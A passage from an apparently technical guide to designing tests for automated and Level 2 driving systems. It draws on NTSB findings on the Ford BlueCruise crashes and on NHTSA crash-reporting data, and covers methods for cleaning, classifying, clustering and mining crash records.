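Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, has a stricter test. Its protocol calls for a warning when a driver looks away for more than 3 seconds at once, or for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB calculated that the San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which exceeds the 10-second limit. This total combined two glances of 5 to 8 seconds each, which had set off alerts, with 4 seconds of final glances.

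That calculation overstates how clearly he broke the European limit. The first alert came 29 seconds before impact, so most of the glance that caused it fell outside the 30-second window, and the known total could be as low as 10 seconds. If he also looked at the road for 2 seconds between the alerts, the count might have reached only 9 by the time of the crash. Before adopting a new rule, a developer should test it on the recorded glances to see when it would have warned the driver.

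The monitor may have misjudged the Philadelphia driver for a different reason. It recorded her as looking at the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. But the one image it saved, taken 2 seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark object that resembles a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators could not examine the phone. They suspected that she had been looking at it and that the monitor had mistaken this for looking at the road.

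### Testing the suspicion

On 21 November 2024, NTSB investigators tried to reproduce the error in a five-step test at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan. They used a parked 2022 Mach-E and a stand-in about as tall as the Philadelphia driver.

1. Ford made the monitor behave as if BlueCruise were on and connected a screen that showed how it classified the driver's gaze.
2. Investigators adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the image from the crash, then placed the driver's face, arms and hands to match as well.
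3. They put two markers low on the windscreen, two just below it and one on top of the steering wheel. The windscreen markers were far enough from the edge of the zone to allow for the camera's maximum error of 4.1 degrees.
4. The driver looked at each target in turn with no phone, with a phone held horizontally and with a phone held vertically. The phone hid the steering-wheel marker, so in those runs he looked at the phone instead.
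5. He said "done" each time his gaze had settled, and investigators recorded the monitor's classification.

The monitor classified the windscreen markers correctly every time. It also correctly classified the markers below the windscreen as off the road, except once, when holding the phone horizontally forced the driver to move his head and the classification switched back and forth. When the driver had no phone, the monitor classified a look at the top of the steering wheel as a look at the instruments. When he looked at the phone, it recorded him as looking through the windscreen, whichever way he held it.

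The cause was the camera's position on the steering column. It faced the driver and could not see anything held between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. It could measure only the direction of his eyes, which would point towards the road even if he was looking at a phone held there.

The runs without a phone strengthen the test because they show that the monitor could recognise a downward look when nothing was in the way. But the test was small, with one driver, one parked car and one recorded classification per target. The driver was about 3 inches taller than the woman in the crash, so his position may not have matched hers exactly. The test shows that the monitor can make this mistake, but it doesn't establish how often that happens or that the woman was reading her phone. The NTSB accordingly found only that the monitor's limitations "would have permitted" her to use the phone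 without an alert.

To make this a regression test, a developer would add drivers of different heights, some with glasses, and several sizes of phone. The car would pass if it gave an alert within a set time. A similar test for the timer flaw could have a driver in a parked car follow the San Antonio sequence of glances, prompted by tones, for a full minute. Neither test needs a moving car or a collision target, so a developer could repeat both for every new version of the software.

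### Earlier crashes with the same pattern

The two Ford crashes resemble four earlier ones that the NTSB investigated, all involving Teslas.

| Crash | What the car struck | How the system checked on the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Semitrailer turning across its path | Force on the steering wheel |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | Stationary fire truck | Force on the steering wheel |
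| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Crash attenuator, a cushion that protects vehicles from a fixed barrier | Force on the steering wheel |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Semitrailer | Force on the steering wheel |
| San Antonio, February 2024 | Stationary car | Direction of gaze |
| Philadelphia, March 2024 | Stationary car | Direction of gaze |

As NTSB chair, Jennifer Homendy said in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* that the Delray Beach sequence closely resembled Williston. Those two belong together as a crossing scenario. In the other four crashes, the car hit something stationary, so a developer should test them separately from the crossing scenario. Like NHTSA's inquiries, these cases are a selection and cannot show how common either kind of crash is.

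All six investigations found that the drivers had relied too much on the automation, in Fords as well as Teslas. Ford used a camera to monitor drivers, which the NTSB called an improvement on relying only on steering force, as Tesla did. But drivers could satisfy either method without watching the road. A touch on the wheel was enough at Williston, and a 0.2-second glance was enough at San Antonio. In Philadelphia, it seems the driver's eyes only had to point forwards, even at a phone. Tests of any new monitor should include people who are trying to do something else without triggering its warnings.

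Ford had also limited hands-free BlueCruise to limited-access highways it had approved, which it calls Blue Zones. The NTSB had recommended this kind of safeguard to other carmakers after Williston. Both 2024 crashes happened on approved highways, inside the system's ODD, so the restriction did not prevent them.

### What existing tests cover

The Mach-E performed well in the braking tests that rating organisations used when Ford built these cars. The table shows how fast a car approaches a stationary vehicle in various tests.

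| Test | Top speed |
|---|---|
| NHTSA's rating programme, as it then was | 45 mph for the warning, 25 mph for automatic braking |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US rating body | 25 mph, raised to 43 mph in April 2025 |
| Euro NCAP, automatic braking | About 50 mph |
| Euro NCAP, adaptive cruise control alone (2025 protocol) | About 81 mph |
| New US federal standard | 62 mph to avoid the collision; 90 mph to start braking |

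NHTSA issued the federal standard, FMVSS 127, in May 2024, and most new light vehicles must comply by September 2029. It covers vehicles ahead that are stationary, slower or braking, and it applies in the dark with low-beam headlights. Up to 62 mph, the car must avoid the collision. Between 62 and about 90 mph, it must brake before impact, but the standard sets no minimum speed reduction.

Both Fords were travelling in that upper range, and the NTSB estimated how much the standard might have helped. A car that stops just in time from 62 mph has to start braking about 45 metres away. If it started braking at the same distance from 74 mph, it would hit the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. According to research cited in the report, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash is about 76 percent at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph. But a car that began braking much later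 would still meet the standard, so the real benefit could be far smaller. At 45 mph, the limit in the Philadelphia work zone, a compliant car would have had to avoid hitting the Elantra.

The three situations in the standard do not include a cut-out. Euro NCAP tests cut-outs, with the hidden vehicle appearing 2 or 3 seconds before a collision would occur, but that vehicle is moving and the test car goes no faster than 56 mph. None of the tests the NTSB describes combines a cut-out with a stationary vehicle at highway speed, as may have happened in Philadelphia.

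### Recommendations that need new tests

The NTSB issued six new recommendations, two of which concern recording data and notifying manufacturers of crashes. Notification was a weakness in these cases, since Ford learned of one crash from an online forum and of the other from the NTSB.

Two more recommendations, one to NHTSA and one to Ford, call for driver monitors that add up short glances, distinguish the road from an object held in front of it, and time their alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. The United States has no performance standard for these functions. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. SAE did not respond, and NHTSA said in 2025 that it had the expertise to do so alone. NHTSA could build on existing tests. Euro NCAP tests for repeated glances and for phones held near the top of the steering wheel, and the Insurance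 Institute for Highway Safety tests with a phone-shaped object.

The remaining two recommendations are harder to turn into tests. One is for the US Department of Transportation to write guidelines for Level 2 systems, including designs that keep drivers engaged and maximum speeds that suit "overall system capabilities". The report gives no way to measure either. For the maximum speed, a tester could find the highest speed at which the car reliably stops for a stationary vehicle at night, then check whether the system will operate above it. BlueCruise allowed 80 mph hands-free and 113 mph with hands on the wheel, both well above the speed at which its cruise control stopped responding to stationary vehicles.

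In its last recommendation, the NTSB asks Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit. The first part is easy to check, because drivers of the 2022 car could switch the braking off and keep using BlueCruise. The second part concerns Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, an optional feature that read speed limits from signs and maps but let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above them. The NTSB inferred that the feature was off in the Philadelphia crash because the car was going faster than it would have allowed. Even with the feature on, the car could have entered the work zone at 65 mph.

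The Ford's map gave the work zone's speed limit as 55 mph, but the posted limit was 45. Ford designed the feature to use the camera's reading when it differs from the map, so a tester can also put a temporary 45 mph sign on a road mapped at 55 and see whether the car slows down.

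## Choosing an incident database and checking its records

NTSB reports describe a small number of crashes in great detail. To find out whether other vehicles have failed in the same way, a tester needs a database, and every database has rules about which events it includes. A tester who does not know those rules can wrongly conclude that vehicles handle a situation well because the database has no records of it.

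The main collection of automated vehicle incidents in the United States is the crash reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also collects reports of collisions and disengagements from companies that test automated vehicles in the state. A disengagement occurs when the automation switches off because of a failure or the test driver takes over for safety. Manufacturers also file a report with NHTSA when they recall vehicles for a safety defect.

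Databases of ordinary crashes are useful too, because people will make the same mistakes around automated vehicles as around each other. NHTSA's Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS) samples police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. NHTSA's Crash Injury Research and Engineering Network (CIREN) studies seriously injured people at trauma centres. Investigators for the older National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey (NMVCCS) tried to reach the scene while the people involved were still there. The German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS) sends teams to injury crashes around Hanover and Dresden.

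| Source | What triggers a record | What it contains | What it omits | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGO, ADS vehicles | A crash with injury or damage, soon after or while the ADS was on | Vehicle, road, object struck, movement before the crash, narrative | Near misses, miles driven, sometimes the narrative | Finding situations that an ADS handles badly |
| SGO, Level 2 vehicles | A serious crash that the company hears about | The same fields | Crashes the company never hears about, minor crashes, miles driven | Finding examples of failures, but not how common they are |
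| California collision reports | A collision involving a test vehicle that causes injury or damage | The company's account and basic facts about the vehicles | Other states, independent checks | Minor crashes and a second account of serious ones |
| California disengagement reports | A failure or safety concern that ends automated driving during a test | Date, type of road, stated cause, test miles | What would have happened without the takeover | Leads to failures that did not end in a crash |
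| Recall filings | A decision that a safety defect exists | The defect, vehicles affected, history, remedy | Problems that nobody has declared a defect | Causes, and fixes that need regression tests |
| CISS | A police-reported crash with a towed passenger vehicle | Scene and damage measurements, injuries, some recorder data | Minor crashes, near misses | Realistic speeds and angles, with weights for national estimates |
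| CIREN | A seriously injured person at a participating trauma centre | Detailed medical and crash evidence | Crashes without serious injury | How particular impacts injure people |
| NMVCCS | A sampled crash from 2005 to 2007 | Evidence from the scene on the events before the crash | Current vehicles and phones | Human errors that lead to crashes |
| GIDAS | An injury crash in one of the study areas | Measurements and a reconstruction | Crashes without injury, most of Germany | Detailed crashes to rebuild in simulation |

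A tester can combine these sources, for example by taking a failure from an SGO report, the defect behind it from a recall filing, and a realistic range of speeds for other road users from CISS or GIDAS.

The causes recorded in human-crash databases need careful interpretation. NMVCCS investigators assigned each crash a "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events, and attributed it to a driver in about 94 percent of cases. NHTSA warned that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault, but people often quote the figure as the share of crashes that automation could prevent. A driver may have failed to see a crossing car because something blocked the view at the junction, and the same obstruction could block an automated vehicle's sensors.

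Disengagement counts are also hard to interpret because a company can lower its count without improving its software, either by testing on easier roads or by telling its drivers to take over less readily. The descriptions of disengagements are still worth reading because they cover failures that didn't lead to a collision. In April 2025 the DMV proposed an overhaul of its reporting rules, so anyone comparing California records from different years should check which rules applied in each.

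### What the Standing General Order covers

The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads in which the ADS or Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The reporting deadline depends on the crash's outcome and the type of system.

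| Outcome | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Five days | Five days |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle involved | Five days | Five days |
| Any vehicle involved needs towing | Five days | No report on this ground alone |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | 15th of the following month | No report |
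| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, but the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month | No report |

The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, which may be long after it happened. Notice can be an unverified claim, such as a customer complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report what it has been told even if it disagrees, so a record can contain an allegation that later turns out to be wrong.

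The 30-second window includes crashes in which a person was driving at the moment of impact. At 70 mph a car covers more than 900 metres in that time. A crash like the one in Katy, where the driver overrode the system with the accelerator, is reportable if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the order, failed attempts to switch the automation on also count. A record therefore does not establish that the automation was in control or that it caused the crash.

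A vehicle can also be "involved" in a crash without touching anything. When a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide, the company must report the crash if somebody alleges that the braking contributed and the outcome meets the other conditions. Such cases help testers find failures they would miss in simulation if they checked only whether the automated vehicle hit something.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, and the narrative. These are among the most important fields for test design. Without the ODD field, a tester cannot tell whether to test the vehicle's handling of the situation or its refusal to operate there. Without the narrative, the tester may know that a car was going straight and hit a parked vehicle, but not that another car had just moved out of the way. NHTSA tells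 companies to mark only the specific text that needs protection. It withholds that text while it reviews the request, which it can reject, so a redacted record may become more complete later.

The order does not cover near misses. For example, Waymo did not have to file a crash report when one of its vehicles passed a stopped school bus in Austin, because there was no impact. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA rejected proposals to broaden reporting and said that requiring reports of near misses or successful automated interventions would increase the burden on companies.

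### The change of rules in June 2025

The NTSB's report on the BlueCruise crashes lists towing among the conditions for reporting a crash that involves a Level 2 system, and a footnote implies that this still applied after June 2025. But the order, which companies have to follow, makes towing alone a trigger only for vehicles with an ADS. The confusion may have come from the previous version of the order, which required reports of towing for both types of system, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

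Suppose a Level 2 car hits a barrier and needs towing, but no airbag deploys and nobody is hurt. This crash would have been reportable in May 2025 but not in July 2025, so a drop in Level 2 reports between those months could come entirely from the change in reporting rules.

The change also removed some minor ADS crashes. Companies previously had to report every ADS crash, but they no longer have to report one with $1,000 or less of damage if another vehicle hit theirs and none of the more serious outcomes occurred. NHTSA said it wanted to filter out many cases in which an automated vehicle was standing still when it was hit. But the rule also excludes a light rear-end collision after a robotaxi brakes for no reason. A tester looking for needless braking should therefore include the records from before June 2025 and California's collision reports.

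NHTSA plans to replace the order with a permanent regulation but had not published a proposal by late May 2026. Its notice that month still described the rule as planned and left the existing requirements unchanged. According to the law firm Sidley, the rule stayed on the regulatory agenda after NHTSA withdrew a separate proposal on automated vehicles, and it might widen what companies have to report. The 2025 amendment extends reporting for three years, to April 2028, although *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, from the law firm Honigman, gave April 2026 as the existing order's expiry date.

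### Crashes that companies never hear about

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Robotaxi operators monitor their own fleets and usually learn of a crash quickly. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, so the manufacturer relies on the owner or on telematics, the data a car transmits to its maker, to learn of a crash.

Ford submitted 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB listed how Ford learned of each crash. The table combines the NTSB's figures for the periods before and after June 2024.

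| How Ford learned of the crash | Reports |
|---|---|
| Driver or driver's representative | 16 |
| Complaint to NHTSA by a vehicle owner | 2 |
| Telematics | 2 |
| NTSB inquiry | 1 |
| Ford's search of social media | 1 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 1 |
| Ford's own testing | 1 |
| Unknown | 11 |

Drivers or their representatives were the source of 16 of the 24 reports with a known source. Two reports are attributed to telematics, but one came from a Ford test of a developmental system, and in the other, according to its description, the driver had reported the crash. So no record clearly shows that Ford discovered a crash of a customer's car through telematics, though some of the 11 reports with no known source may involve crashes it discovered that way.

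Ford had not designed its telematics to find reportable crashes, and the data did not show whether an airbag had deployed. After the Philadelphia crash, the car automatically called 911, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on. Ford learned of that crash about a month after it happened, and of the San Antonio crash after nearly two weeks. Either crash could easily have been left out of the database.

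Relying on drivers also affects which crashes the database includes. The driver has to survive, remember that the system was on, connect it with the crash and tell somebody. Some drivers will have a reason not to mention the system, while others may blame it for their own mistake. The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not show the full extent of Level 2 crashes or the factors that contribute to them.

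One of its recommendations is that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes automatically. This would help with crashes that manufacturers never hear about, but a notification is of limited use if the car has not recorded what the automation was doing. US rules do not require cars to record the state of a Level 2 system, and NHTSA did not add this requirement in 2024 when it extended the period that crash recorders must cover from 5 seconds to 20. The NTSB said that without Ford's help, neither its investigators nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on in the two crashes.

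### Why a count is not a crash rate

Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. The carmaker with the next highest number reported 99. These counts are not enough to establish that Tesla's system is far more dangerous than the others.

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = crashes per mile × miles driven × share of crashes that the company learns about

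Suppose two companies' Level 2 systems are each used for 100 million miles. The first system has one reportable crash per million miles and the second has two, so they have 100 and 200 crashes. If the first company learns of 90 percent of its crashes and the second learns of 20 percent, they will report 90 and 40. The second system would have fewer reported crashes even though it crashed twice as often.

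Telematics accounts for much of the gap in reported incidents between Tesla and the other companies, though perhaps not all of it. Tesla listed telematics as the source for 83 percent of its incidents. Removing those incidents would leave about 415, still four times the next company's total. The comparison is rough because some drivers would have reported their crashes to Tesla if the car had not sent the data. The remaining difference could reflect more cars, more miles with the system on, better reporting by drivers or a higher crash rate.

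The low numbers from other companies are suspicious. Nine carmakers reported fewer than ten incidents each in four and a half years. Yet more than half of the 2023 models from a group of major manufacturers, excluding Tesla, had the equipment for Level 2 driving, according to a study that the NTSB cited.

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, therefore warns that the crash counts do not account for exposure, meaning the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened. Total mileage alone would not be enough to compare systems fairly. A system used mainly on motorways encounters fewer pedestrians per mile than a robotaxi in a city centre, so an analyst would need mileage by road type and, ideally, by time of day.

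Official totals also need checking. The NTSB found 35 Ford reports in NHTSA's data files, but NHTSA's online charts showed 31. The NTSB thought NHTSA had probably decided that some of the reports were unnecessary, for example because BlueCruise had been off. In the supporting statements where it estimates paperwork, NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial Level 2 reports a year, which it calls a high-end estimate. The NTSB's figures imply only about 2,870 incidents from July 2021 to December 2025, so NHTSA's forecast shouldn't be cited as the annual number of Level 2 crashes.

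A tester can still write a scenario from a well-documented report in an incomplete database, because one crash is enough to show that a situation can occur. The missing data become a problem when the tester ranks scenarios by how often they appear, or drops one because a particular company has never reported it.

### What Cruise's first reports omitted

A crash record can be misleading even when the company knows about the crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

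Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. At the time, companies had to file an initial report on such a crash within one day and an update within ten. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to review its response, found that staff already knew about the dragging when the company filed its first report, so the short deadline does not explain the omission. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete reporting.

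Because of this omission, a developer who read the first account would probably have written a scenario in which another vehicle throws a pedestrian into the lane, and would have ended the run at impact. That test would measure how quickly the vehicle braked, but it could not reproduce the second movement, which was the failure Cruise most clearly needed to fix.

Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for the law firm's review, found that the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after that kind of side impact, but the car should have stayed where it was. Exponent also found that the woman's lower legs were in a side camera's view after the impact. The system detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision.

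This implies a test of what the vehicle does after a collision, which is when most collision tests end. In simulation, the tester puts a pedestrian under or beside the vehicle after an impact and continues the run for at least a minute. The vehicle passes if it stays still until someone has confirmed that the area around and under it is clear. The tester also records how far the vehicle moves after first contact.

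Several variations would separate the two faults that Exponent found:

- Move the point of contact from the centre of the bumper to the corner and along the side, to find where the software changes its classification of the impact.
- Give the software the wrong impact location on purpose. It should still stay put if any sensor suggests that a person is nearby.
- Hide the person from all the cameras after the impact. The vehicle should not treat the loss of a tracked pedestrian as evidence that the road is clear.
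- Have another car scrape the vehicle's side, with nobody on foot nearby. Pulling over may be the safer response here, so this run checks that the developer has not simply programmed the vehicle to block traffic after every contact.

A developer can run the same tests on vehicles that were not at fault for the original impact. In San Francisco, the human driver caused that impact, but this did not change what the robotaxi should have done after it stopped.

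### Cleaning the records

An analyst should clean the SGO data before counting crashes or choosing scenarios from them. The files contain reports as companies submitted them, apart from some redactions and a few fields that NHTSA adds. The procedure below assumes the analyst keeps an untouched copy of every file.

1. **Separate the reporting periods.** NHTSA publishes data from before 16 June 2025 in an archive, and the newer files have different fields. The analyst adds a column showing which version of the order applied. NHTSA's web page warned that its field definitions still reflected the previous version when it released the first files under the new one, so a familiar column name may not have the definition that the document gives it.

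2. **Merge the updates.** Every update keeps the original Report ID but gets a new Report Version. The analyst uses the latest version for the main record and keeps the earlier ones, because the changes can be informative. If an update adds a second impact or moves the crash outside the ODD, the scenario has to change too.

3. **Merge reports from different companies.** A vehicle's manufacturer and its operator may both report the same crash, especially in the older data. NHTSA adds a Same Incident ID to link such reports, but the ID can be missing or wrong if a company entered the vehicle's identification number incorrectly. The analyst should also look for matches in the month, place, vehicle model and narrative. The public files do not give the day of the crash or the last six characters of the identification number, so two similar crashes at a busy junction can be difficult to tell apart.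 If the narratives do not settle the question, it is safer to label them a possible duplicate than to merge them.

4. **Check which system was on, and when.** Companies have sometimes classified a Level 2 system as an ADS or the reverse. NHTSA puts reports with no stated system type in a separate "Other" file, which an analyst who downloads only the ADS and Level 2 files will miss. For each crash, the analyst records whether the automation was on at impact, had switched off or been overridden in the previous 30 seconds, or had rejected an attempt to engage it. These lead to different tests.

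5. **Compare the account with other evidence.** A police report may give the position of the vehicles, witness statements and injuries that the company did not know about. Video can show what happened after the first impact. For crashes in California, the DMV's collision report provides another account, although the same company wrote it and may have left out the same facts. When sources disagree, the analyst keeps both versions and notes where each came from, as with the early accounts of the Tempe and Katy crashes.

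6. **Mark what is unknown.** An empty field can mean that the company did not know the answer, that it asked NHTSA to withhold it, or that the form no longer included the question. These need separate labels, and none of them should become "no". A company has to submit certain new information if it receives it, but the order does not make it go looking, so some unknowns will stay that way.

Suppose an analyst searches for automated vehicles that hit parked cars and finds five rows. Two are versions of the same report, and a third is another company's report of the same crash. According to the latest version of the fourth, a test driver had switched the ADS off 40 seconds before the crash, which puts it outside the reporting window. In the fifth, the company has redacted the narrative, and there is no police report or video. The analyst now has one crash detailed enough to turn into a test,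 one to exclude, and one to keep on file in case NHTSA releases the narrative.

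## Searching the records for patterns and rare cases

Once the records are clean, the quickest way to find situations to test is to sort the records into existing crash types. If those types are too coarse, an analyst can code the order of events in each crash, extract details from the written accounts, or compare the crashes with those of human drivers.

### Sorting crashes into known types

A pre-crash typology is a list of situations that lead to crashes, each defined by how the vehicles were moving and by the critical event just before the collision. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007), a report for NHTSA, lists 37 such situations, drawn from a national database of crashes that police reported in 2004. To classify a crash, an analyst reads the report for the vehicle's movement and the critical event, then assigns the crash to one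 type, or to "other" if none fits.

In the typology, the Williston crash would be a left turn across the path from the opposite direction at a junction without signals, and the Tempe crash would be a pedestrian crash with no prior manoeuvre by the vehicle. Both BlueCruise crashes would count as "lead vehicle stopped", although only the one in Philadelphia may have been a cut-out. The typology also covers only the moments before a collision, so it does not include what Cruise's robotaxi did after hitting the pedestrian.

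Najm and colleagues ranked the types by number of crashes, economic cost and "functional years lost", which combines years of life lost through deaths with years of normal functioning lost through injuries. The table shows every type in the top five for crashes or years lost. A dash means the type was outside the top five on that measure.

| Situation | Crashes in 2004 | Rank | Years lost | Rank |
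|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped | 975,000 | 1 | 240,000 | 3 |
| Loss of control without prior action by the vehicle | 529,000 | 2 | 478,000 | 1 |
| Vehicle turning at a junction without signals | 435,000 | 3 | – | – |
| Lead vehicle slowing | 428,000 | 4 | – | – |
| Leaving the road without a prior manoeuvre | 334,000 | 5 | 270,000 | 2 |
| Vehicles from opposite directions, no manoeuvre | – | – | 206,000 | 4 |
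| Straight crossing paths at a junction without signals | – | – | 174,000 | 5 |

A developer who tested only the five most frequent crash types would leave out crashes between vehicles travelling in opposite directions. There were at most 334,000 of these, so each caused an average loss of at least 0.6 years, compared with about 0.25 for a crash into a stopped vehicle.

The ranking also reflects how humans drive. An ADS does not fall asleep and drift off the road, but it might leave the road for another reason, such as misdetecting the lane markings. The typology is therefore more useful for ADS testing as a checklist of situations than as an order of priority.

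*Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) replaced the list with 36 types in nine groups. The groups cover 94 percent of fatal crashes and 89 percent of all crashes reported to police. Reports of the remaining 11 percent are worth reading one at a time, because they are likely to include unusual situations.

### Coding the order of events

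A typology gives each crash a single label, which loses the order of events. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021) kept it in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*. They started with 233 collision reports that companies had filed in California by the end of 2019 and selected the 168 in which the car was driving itself before the collision or before a disengagement that preceded it.

1. One of the authors read each narrative and wrote down its events as short phrases, such as "v1 stop", where v1 is the automated car.
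2. The author replaced the phrases with 35 standard labels. Fourteen described actions by the automated car, 14 actions by the other party to the collision, and seven actions by a third party.
3. The team measured how far apart each pair of sequences was, by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one into the other. For example, "stops, other car passes on the right, other car hits it" becomes "stops, moves off, other car passes on the right, other car hits it" with one insertion, so the distance is 1.
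4. A clustering algorithm chose a few crashes as centres and assigned every other crash to the nearest one. It kept swapping centres for as long as this reduced the total distance.
5. The team tried between two and ten groups and settled on seven.

(Anyone reproducing step 3 should know that the pseudocode in the paper takes the largest of three costs where it needs the smallest.)

| Group | Typical sequence | Crashes |
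|---|---|---|
| Stop | The automated car stops and another road user hits it | 57 |
| Disengage-deceleration | The automated car slows and the automation disengages | 35 |
| Moving-unexpected | Another road user hits the automated car as it moves off or drives on | 31 |
| Yield | The automated car gives way and another road user hits it | 15 |
| Hesitation | The automated car stops, moves off and stops again | 13 |
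| Hit others | The automation disengages and the car hits something | 9 |
| Left turn | Another road user hits the automated car as it turns left | 8 |

Another road user hit the automated car in 92 percent of the sequences, and the automated car had stopped first in 40 percent. These proportions are now mainly of historical interest, because Waymo and Cruise filed 94 percent of the reports and the mix of groups changed significantly even between 2015 and 2019.

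The boundaries between the groups are also partly a matter of convenience. Song and colleagues checked them with the silhouette measure. If *a* is a crash's average distance from the others in its group and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group, its silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. A value near 1 means that the crash clearly belongs in its group, and a value near 0 means that it could go in either. The average was 0.42, and one group averaged only 0.14. Ten groups scored slightly higher than seven, but the team chose seven because fewer groups would be easier to interpret.

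Clustering can also hide the case a tester most wants to see. The automated car hit something in ten of the 168 crashes. In nine of them, the automation had disengaged before the impact, so a person may have been driving. In the tenth, the car stopped, merged left and hit another road user, with no disengagement in the sequence. The algorithm put this crash in the "Stop" group with 56 others, and in all of those something else had hit the automated car. The algorithm gives every substitution the same weight, so changing who hit whom counts no more than changing a left merge to a right one. An analyst can give that substitution more weight or, before running the algorithm, list every crash in which the automated car hit something.

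Song and colleagues had one person do all the coding to keep it consistent, so nobody can tell how often a second person would have chosen different labels. Measuring this requires two people to code the same sample independently. Suppose they sort 100 reports by whether the automated car had stopped or was still slowing when another vehicle hit it, and they agree on 80. If each chose "stopped" 60 times, they would agree on about 52 by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is then (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. That is too low to rely on the distinction without first reading the 20 disputed reports, which may show that the definition of "stopped" is too vague.

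**Small samples** are the other risk. The paper reports that a disengagement followed 100 percent of the events in which the other party slowed down, but there was only one such event. It also found no significant association between the seven groups and injury (p = 0.47). Merging the seven groups into two lowered the p-value to 0.08, which the paper calls "more significant". That is still above the usual threshold of 0.05, and merging groups after seeing the first result makes a low p-value easier to get. Printing the count next to every percentage shows when a sample is too small. To guard against misleading results from regrouping, the analyst can check whether a pattern found in one year's reports also appears in the next year's.

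### Mining the narratives

Reading every narrative by hand is slow when there are many reports, so researchers have tried to automate it. An early method, topic modelling, finds words that tend to occur together and treats each set as a theme. Song and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Alambeigi, McDonald and Tankasala that applied topic modelling to 167 California crashes. The study found five themes, including sideswipes during overtaking on the left and rear-end crashes with a vehicle stopped at an intersection. These themes are recognisable situations, but they do not give the order of events.

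A 2020 study by Das and colleagues grouped 151 crashes by the entries in the boxes on the report form. Three of its six groups consisted of crashes with unknown values in several boxes, and a fourth contained a single crash. The three groups with unknown values may reflect how companies filled in the form more than how the cars crashed. An analyst can check this by removing the incomplete records, repeating the grouping and seeing whether the same groups appear.

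The tick boxes can be wrong as well as empty. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) used software to read the text and tick marks on scanned California reports and checked its output against labels entered by hand. They could identify some injuries and some crashes involving vulnerable road users only from the narratives, so a tester who searched for pedestrian crashes by tick box would have missed cases.

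More recent work uses more powerful statistical methods, but these do not necessarily produce better scenarios. He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, used machine learning to find which factors in California crash reports were associated with more severe outcomes. They also analysed emergency braking by driverless taxis in China and surveyed road users about risk. Across the three analyses, the risk factors included weekdays, multiple lanes and roads with central medians. A tester can put a median into a simulation, but "weekday" must stand for something else, perhaps heavier traffic, which the test would have to vary instead. The braking data may be more useful, since emergency braking can happen without a crash and the data can therefore include events missing from crash reports.

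Large language models can convert a crash narrative directly into a coded sequence of events. An analyst would give the model the narrative and a list of permitted labels with their definitions, and ask for the events in order. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) surveys research published up to May 2025 on using such models, and related ones that handle images and sensor data, to generate and analyse driving scenarios.

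The main danger is that the model will supply details the narrative lacks. For example, a report may state only that the vehicle was waiting at a red light when a car touched its rear bumper. If asked for the other car's speed, the model may output "10 mph" because that is typical of such crashes. The figure looks plausible and would go into a concrete scenario as if someone had measured it.

Several checks can catch this:

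- Let the model answer "not stated" for any field, and make it copy the words that support every other answer. A simple program can then confirm that those words are in the narrative.
- Delete a detail, such as the weather, from some narratives and run them again. If the model still gives the weather, it is guessing.
- Include some narratives that the company has fully redacted. The only correct output for these is that nothing is known.
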